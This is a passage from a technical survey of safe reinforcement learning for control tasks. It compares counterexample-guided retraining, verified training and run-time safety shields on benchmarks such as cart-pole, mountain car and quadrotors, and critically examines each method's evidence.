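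One remedy is to choose a fixed share of episodes at random. If a tenth of the episodes use ordinary random starts, no failure can have a weight above ten. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this when collecting training data. Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary random test alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples.

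Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered all the important failures, because their estimates would have varied wildly if it had missed some. They also compared the estimates with the true failure rate, which took 20 million ordinary episodes to measure on the humanoid. A tester who uses the method because ordinary testing takes too many episodes could not run this check.

### Training from harder starts

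Once testing has found a policy's failures, the policy can be retrained on them. Kang et al. retrained agents on the crashes that each fuzzer had found. Crashes from most of the fuzzers made the agents more robust, and those from fuzzers designed to find varied crashes helped most. He et al. trained a failure predictor, used it to choose scenarios for retraining, and repeated the process for several rounds. Failure rates fell by 59% to 67% on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot arm.

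Training on hard cases can make a policy worse at ordinary ones. He et al. show this with a small classification problem and two training sets of equal size, each with ten hard examples for every 100 ordinary ones. The first set covered one kind of hard example and ten kinds of ordinary example, and the second covered ten hard kinds and one ordinary kind. Training on the second set instead of the first raised accuracy from 45% to 77% on the hard kinds that the first set lacked, but lowered it from 92% to 71% on ordinary examples. So they keep the original policy and, on most tasks, use the retrained one only in situations that the predictor rates as risky.

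A physical model can also supply hard starting states, without any search. In *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025) use a simplified model to calculate a safety envelope, an ellipsoid of states around the balanced position. The policy should always keep the system inside this envelope. They start the training episodes on its surface, where a small disturbance could push the system out.

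On a cart-pole with different limits from Gymnasium's, they used 85 such starts twice each. Only one of the 170 training episodes broke a safety limit, compared with 154 of 170 with random starts. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the random starts came from a box around the ellipsoid, and a four-dimensional ellipsoid fills at most 31% of such a box. At least 69% of the box therefore lay outside the envelope, and the box included states from which no controller could recover.

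The tests after training are better evidence. In them, the policy trained from surface starts stayed inside the envelope from a larger range of starts. This was partly due to a conventional controller, which supplied some of each action. On a simulated quadrotor, Cao and colleagues also trained a policy from surface starts without that controller. After 400 episodes, they found no start from which it stayed inside the envelope.

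### Retraining on a checker's counterexamples

VESPA, the method by König and colleagues, retrains decision trees on the regions where a reachability proof failed. On cart-pole it works as follows:

1. Check the tree until a box of states first leaves the safe set.
2. Take the part of the box outside the safe set and undo its last ten actions, one at a time. This gives a region of states ten steps before the violation.
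3. Train the tree for 100,000 steps. Half of the episodes start in these regions, and half start in the ordinary start box.
4. Check the new tree. Keep it only if the proof covers at least as many steps as before, then repeat, up to 11 times.

Practice has to start before the violation, because by that point the pole has already fallen too far or the cart has left the track. Starting ten steps earlier gives the policy a fifth of a second to avoid this. König and colleagues chose ten after testing 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps on separate trees. Each region gets an equal share of the practice, however small the region, so the tree can practise on cases that ordinary training might never include. The ordinary starts help keep the tree from forgetting what it has learned.

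In mountain car, the policy fails if the car doesn't reach the hilltop within 200 steps, and the cause may be the very first swing. VESPA therefore goes back all 200 steps and trains from the start positions for which the proof failed.

#### Results with and without counterexamples

König and colleagues compared VESPA with a version of the same loop that uses only ordinary start states. Both loops check every new tree and discard the worse ones, so the comparison isolates the effect of the counterexamples.

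| Measure | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, mean verified safe steps before retraining | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| After two rounds | At least 85.1 | At least 74.5 |
| After the last round | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole runs stopped by lack of memory | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mountain-car runs that ended in a full proof | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

No cart-pole run reached a 200-step proof. Most of the improvement did not require counterexamples, since ordinary retraining and discarding the worse trees added about 21 steps, compared with 29 for VESPA. The memory limit may hide part of VESPA's advantage because it cut short more of VESPA's runs. After three rounds, when the limit had less effect, VESPA's tree had more verified steps in 26 of 48 matched pairs and fewer in five.

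Some of the gain may come from making the trees easier to check rather than safer. Most of the first violations that König and colleagues re-examined on cart-pole were false alarms, so some of the retraining probably started from states that no real episode reaches. They argue that false alarms either do not occur or are too minor to impair the retraining, but the results support only the second possibility. Simulating millions of episodes before and after retraining would show whether real failures had become rarer, but they report no such comparison.

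The mountain-car results are stronger because they include complete proofs. None of the 12 original trees had a complete proof, and on average the checker could prove success for only 55.7% of the start intervals. After retraining, 53 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start position.

VESPA's advantage over ordinary retraining is less certain. Of the 60 matched pairs, both methods reached a proof in 42, only VESPA did in 11, and only ordinary retraining did in four. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. The pairs also share a small number of original trees, which weakens the evidence further.

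#### Why the cart-pole score fell

VESPA's longer proofs on cart-pole came with a fall in mean return from 496 to 423. The step-200 cut-off described earlier can explain only part of this fall, because ordinary retraining had the same cut-off and its mean return fell only to 477.

Two features of the loop may explain the rest. Episodes that start from a counterexample are shorter than ordinary ones, because they begin partway through and still stop at step 200. If the first violation is at step 64, for example, they begin at step 54 and last at most 146 steps. The rule for keeping a new tree also does not depend on return, so a tree with one more verified step can replace one that balances for much longer. About half of the fall came in the first round. Requiring a minimum return might have prevented some of the fall, but it might also have shortened the proofs.

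On mountain car, mean return rose from 84 to 92 with both methods, so longer proofs do not always reduce performance.

### Other ways to combine checking and training

SMC-ES, described in the previous section, also retrains on the failures it finds, but it finds them by random simulation. Other methods differ in how they find failures and how they change the policy.

#### Refining the states the policy can distinguish

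*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) makes the policy easier to check from the start. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network only the limits of the current box, so the network takes the same action everywhere in that box. A checker then computes which boxes can lead to which others. If the safety property fails in a box, the method splits the box into smaller ones, trains the network again and repeats the check. The method does not test whether a counterexample is real, so false alarms lead to extra rounds of training.

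On cart-pole, a policy trained with Trainify and an ordinary one both had a mean return of 500 over 100 episodes. But simulations found 12 violations by the ordinary policy and none by the Trainify policy, which also passed the formal check. Jin and colleagues do not give the number of simulated runs, so the ordinary policy's failure rate is unknown. They also state the safety property for n steps without giving n, which makes the proof hard to compare with the others.

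The proof also depends on calculating the limits of each next box correctly. Jin and colleagues use a general numerical optimiser, which may not always find the true maximum. In their worked mountain-car example, the printed range for the next velocity stops at 0.0165, but their own formula allows values up to 0.0189. If the program made the same error, it could miss reachable states.

#### Extending the proof one step at a time

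Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use a checker during training to compute bounds on the states the policy can reach. The training objective adds a penalty when those bounds overlap the unsafe region. Training first aims to prove the policy safe for one step, then two, and so on. The method also stores regions that came close to failure and keeps training on them, so that the policy stays safe at earlier steps.

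If one policy cannot handle every start state, the method trains extra policies for the regions that still lack a proof. Each episode then uses the policy verified for its start state, which requires accurate knowledge of that state. The table compares the results with the best of five other safe-learning methods.

| Task | Steps proved | Best of the other methods | Mean reward | Mean reward of the other methods |
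|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | About 320 to 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 287 to 393 |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 339 to 411 |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 362 to 374 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 15 | 4 | 122 | 79 to 145 |

Lane following shows how a few difficult starts can limit a proof. The other methods were safe from at least 99.9% of sampled starts over full 500-step episodes. For one of them, the checker could prove 80 safe steps for 99.8% of the start regions, but only seven for all the regions. The new method closed that gap, but its reward was about a third lower than the lowest reward among the other methods. On the other tasks, its reward was similar to theirs or better.

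The proofs stop well before the end of each episode, and the evidence for the remaining steps comes from simulations. None of the ten million sampled starts per task led to a failure within 500 steps, which puts the failure rate below about 3 in ten million at 95% confidence. Both the proofs and the simulations use neural networks that approximate the physics, so the results may not hold exactly for the original systems.

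#### Fixing individual decisions

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, edit the policy directly. Their policies consist of about 20 decision trees. Each tree gives every action a value, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. The debugging loop has four parts:

1. Fuzzing looks for runs that end in an unsafe state.
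2. Fault analysis finds the decision that made safety impossible to guarantee. A car may stop correctly at many red lights before it makes the one decision that leads to a crash.
3. An optimiser changes the values in the trees as little as possible, so that the policy no longer makes any of the faulty decisions found so far.
4. When fuzzing finds no new faults, a verifier looks for any remaining unsafe run or proves that none exists.

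VESPA always steps back ten steps on cart-pole, whereas this analysis identifies the exact decision to change. Changing the values also affects other states that share the same leaves, so a repair can generalise. On an inverted-pendulum task, changing the values reduced the share of unsafe starts from 2.9% to 0.0%, while blocking the same 357 faulty decisions one by one left it at 2.9%.

Fuzzing can miss failures, so finding none is poor evidence that a policy is safe. In one of the delivery tasks, with a truck on icy roads, the loop that relied on fuzzing alone stopped while 29.3% of the tested starts could still lead to an unsafe state. The verifier found another unsafe run, and after further repairs the verifier proved the policy safe.

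Cascioli and colleagues obtained proofs for six of the 21 problems in their main results. The repairs usually left the policy at least as likely to reach its goal. In one block-stacking task, however, the success rate fell from 92% to 37% because the repaired policy kept repeating the same moves.

On the three tasks with continuous states, including the inverted pendulum, the verifier ran out of memory. The evidence for these tasks comes from 10,000 separate test starts, of which 0.0% (rounded) were unsafe. Even if there were four failures and the figure was rounded down, the true share of starts on which this test would find a failure is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

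## Overriding unsafe actions at run time

Each retrained version of a policy needs its own proof or test. A shield, which many engineers call a safety filter, avoids this by adding a second component that can replace the policy's actions. The safety proof covers this component, which is usually much simpler than the policy, and the policy itself stays uncertified.

### Model predictive shielding on cart-pole

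*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a method that checks each action just before the system carries it out. Bastani tested it on a cart-pole where the policy sets the cart's acceleration on a continuous scale. The cart should move right at a speed of 0.1 while the pole stays within 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) of vertical, with no limit on the cart's position.

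The shield needs a backup policy, which has two parts. A simple linear controller holds the pole upright wherever the cart happens to be, and comes with a proved invariant set of states around that position. A neural network, the recovery policy, tries to bring the system into the invariant set from further away. It needs no proof, because the shield simulates what it would do before relying on it. At every step, the shield does the following:

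1. It takes the action that the learned policy proposes and simulates one step to find the next state.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to 100 steps.
3. If the simulation enters the invariant set before the pole passes its limit, the next state is "recoverable" and the shield allows the proposed action.
4. If the pole passes the limit first, or the 100 steps run out, the shield uses the backup policy's action instead.

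The learned policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

The one-variable system from the explanation of invariants (new x = 2x + u, with pushes of at most 1 and failure at 2 or −2) provides a numerical example of the check. The backup is the policy used there, with the same invariant set from −0.8 to 0.8.

| Current x | Proposed push | Next x | One backup step later | Shield's choice |
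|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8, inside the invariant set | Allow the push |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.4, a failure | Use the backup, which leads to 0.24 |

When x is 1.7, the system is still within the limits, but no permitted push can prevent a failure. A monitor that intervenes only when x reaches 2 would therefore be too late.

#### The argument by induction

The safety proof shows that a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state. Every permitted start state must lie in the invariant set, so the first state is recoverable. At each later step there are two cases:

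- If the shield allows the learned policy's action, it has already checked that the next state is recoverable.
- If the shield uses the backup action, the current state is recoverable, so the backup policy can reach the invariant set safely from it. After one step of that route, the rest of the route is still available. If the system is already in the invariant set, it stays there.

The shield keeps the system in recoverable states, all of which are safe, so the system stays safe indefinitely even though each check covers only about 100 steps. This argument does not depend on the learned policy, so it still holds after retraining.

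#### The experiment

Bastani trained the learned and recovery policies on 200-step episodes, then ran 100 random rollouts at that length and at 1,000 steps. The baselines were the learned policy alone and a shield that lacks the recovery policy and can never let the system leave the invariant set.

| Controller | Distance travelled in 200 steps | Safety over 200 steps | Safety over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
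| Learned policy alone | Longest | 100% | Almost 0% |
| Full shield | Shorter | 100% | 100% |
| Shield without recovery policy | Shortest | 100% | 100% |

The learned policy also fails late, and it looks perfectly safe in episodes of the length used for training. The "almost 0%" figure is probably the share of rollouts that are safe throughout, though its exact meaning is unclear. Bastani defines safety as the share of visited states that are safe, but by that definition a policy that is safe for its first 200 steps would score at least 20% over 1,000 steps.

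The shield's proof also has a gap. The method for computing the invariant set requires polynomial equations, but cart-pole's equations contain sines and cosines. Bastani used a polynomial approximation and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee no longer holds, though the approximation is very accurate. Without the proof, 100 rollouts with no failures show only that the failure rate is below 2.95% at 95% confidence.

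### Shields built from a finite model

An older kind of shield does most of its computation in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the environment by a finite model and treats safety as a game in which the shield picks actions and an opponent picks the worst response the model allows. Solving the game gives every state from which the shield can avoid failure forever. At run time, the shield forbids any action that could lead out of those states.

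In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the tank could gain 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Computing this shield took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as the model permits, but a coarse model can make it far too cautious. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes a cart-pole shield built by dividing the pole's angle and angular velocity into a grid. A cell counts as safe if some push leads only to safe cells, and the method removes unsafe cells until nothing changes. A 30-by-30 grid gave a working shield. With a 20-by-20 grid, the method removed every cell, because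 larger cells group states that need different pushes. Changing the coordinates to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe states made a 20-by-20 grid work too.

This shield does not limit the cart's position. Dividing all four state variables into 30 intervals each would take 810,000 cells instead of 900. The program also finds the moves between cells by sampling states, so it could miss one. On a bouncing-ball task, sampling took 19 minutes, while a guaranteed analysis took 41 hours.

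A finite model can also include probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two shields for an agent that can slip into lava. One allows a risk of up to 1%, and the other up to 0.1%. With either shield, the agent still committed a small number of violations during training. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule.

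### Shields with a learned model

If the equations are unknown, a shield can learn them from data, but its guarantee then holds only with some probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The shield predicts a region for the system's state at each future step under the backup policy. It allows the proposed action only if all these regions are safe and the last lies inside the invariant set.

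The permitted risks add up over an episode. On cart-pole, a risk of one in 10,000 at each step gives a guaranteed 98% chance that a 200-step episode is safe. This guarantee holds only if the model's uncertainty margins are reliable. Early in training they were not, and violations occurred. By the end of training, the measured safety rate was 100% on every task, averaged over five runs.

The method still requires the user to supply a backup controller and a proved invariant set, and finding that set takes some knowledge of the physics.

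### What a shield depends on

With a shield, the backup policy has to be verified instead of the learned one. Defenders of shields argue that this is easier, since the backup can be a linear controller that only has to keep the system safe near a resting point. One shield can also protect any number of learned policies, as long as the physics and the definition of failure stay the same. Verification is still hard on complex machines, where Goodall reports that proving that a large enough set of states is invariant remains an open problem.

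A shield needs a model of the system, and if the real system responds differently from the model, the shield may allow a fatal action. Alshiekh and colleagues accept the need for a model as the main drawback but argue that it is unavoidable, because a shield cannot determine which actions to forbid without one. They add that the model can be coarse if it includes everything the environment might do. The water-tank shield, for example, needs the limits on the flow but not the heater's energy use. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends Bastani's method to random disturbances, though Goodall objects that it relies on heuristics that break the guarantee.

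In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) try to build a shield without a model. The user lists some unsafe actions, the shield blocks them, and the agent learns to avoid similar ones. This takes less work, but the shield cannot block a dangerous action if the user did not list it and the agent has not yet learned to avoid it. Their analysis covers only deterministic environments.

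**The shield needs accurate state estimates.** In the one-variable system, suppose x is 0.51 but the sensor reads 0.49, and the learned policy proposes no push. The shield predicts a next state of 0.98, from which the backup policy can recover, and allows the action. The true next state is 1.02, which leads to failure six steps later whatever the backup does. Bastani assumes accurate perception. Goodall includes sensor noise in the predicted regions, which works if the noise is normally distributed with a known size.

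A shield needs to stay in place at deployment, because training under it does not make the learned policy safe without it. When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the programmer can either penalise the agent for proposing it or give the agent the reward from the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that the final policy can still propose unsafe actions in either case. Goodall's learned policies were still unsafe without the shield at the end of training.

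Defenders of shielding argue that keeping the shield takes little computation. Bastani's check simulates about 100 steps per decision, and if it runs out of time, the system can safely use the backup action. The computer must still produce that action in time, so the shield has to be as dependable as any other safety-critical part.

### When a cautious shield blocks the task

A backup policy that aims only to reach a safe resting point can stop the agent from doing anything useful. For example, a robot's backup policy may brake for an obstacle that the robot could have steered around. Goodall compared several methods on Bastani's version of cart-pole, with a reward for moving at the target speed. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian have no shield and only limit expected violations. Dynamic model predictive shielding is a later version of Bastani's method.

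| Method | Mean return | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goodall's learned-model shield | 31 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 43 | 100% |
| Dynamic model predictive shielding | 65 | 100% |
| CPO | 152 | 98% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 171 | 81% |

The shields prevented violations, but their return was less than half of CPO's. The ranking among the shields is uncertain because each mean comes from five runs with large variation, and the two predictive shields had the exact equations and no noise. When the only task was to balance the pole, all three shields reached the maximum return of 200.

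In a more extreme case, the Hopper robot, Goodall's shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot scored exactly 1,000, all from the bonus for staying healthy throughout the episode and none from moving forward. By comparison, the policies of Curcio and colleagues had certified returns of 3,763.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a dynamic version of the method. When the shield rejects an action, a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward among those that pass only through recoverable states. The robot can then steer around the obstacle, because it could still brake safely at every point on the new route. If the planner finds no such sequence, the original backup policy takes over.

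On 13 tasks, this method overrode the learned policy 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% higher returns. The planner's computation grows exponentially with how far ahead it plans, but Banerjee and colleagues found that short plans were enough in practice.

#### Can a shielded policy be as good as any safe policy?

A more general reply appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run compared with the best policy that never fails. In their theorem, a perfect filter replaces any action that could lead out of the maximal controlled invariant set, where staying safe forever is still possible, and leaves all other actions alone. The theorem also assumes that:

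- every training episode starts inside the set
- the physics, the reward rule and the filter do not change over time
- rewards are bounded.

Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes a in state s, and Q(s, a) for the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The central step of the proof is

> max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

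The two sides are equal because the filter lets every safe action through and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The best filtered choice is therefore as good as the best safe choice in every state. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges with the filter in place, provided it still explores enough.

The policy receives no information about the filter, but the filter must run during both training and deployment. The theorem does not cover a policy trained without a filter and shielded afterwards. Bastani shielded such a policy in an experiment, and the shield reduced the distance travelled. The theorem also concerns the limit of training and does not bound how long training takes.

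#### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheel-drive car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car drives to a target without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In Circle, it drives fast around a circle inside a wall. They trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, under two filters. The rollout filter works like Bastani's shield, with a learned fallback policy and a stationary car as the safe end state. The value filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether a state is safe.

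The rollout filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The value filter had some, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. On Goal, both filtered policies matched the final return of the unfiltered one. On Circle, the rollout filter gave a clearly higher return than any other method.

These experiments support filtering as a practical method, but they do not test the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The theorem also cannot explain why the rollout filter beat unfiltered SAC on Circle. The unfiltered agent could take every action the filtered one could, so it must have stopped improving before it reached the best possible return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by keeping the agent from wasting training on unsafe actions.

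The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy. According to the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the fallback policy was trained separately for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the one with the best returns and fewest violations, so the reported results may overstate how well that filter performs.

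The main obstacle to using the theorem is computing a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues say that the standard numerical method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and their car has at least 40 observation variables. The rollout filter avoids that computation, but it must simulate the car's future at every step, so a physical robot would need an accurate model to use it.
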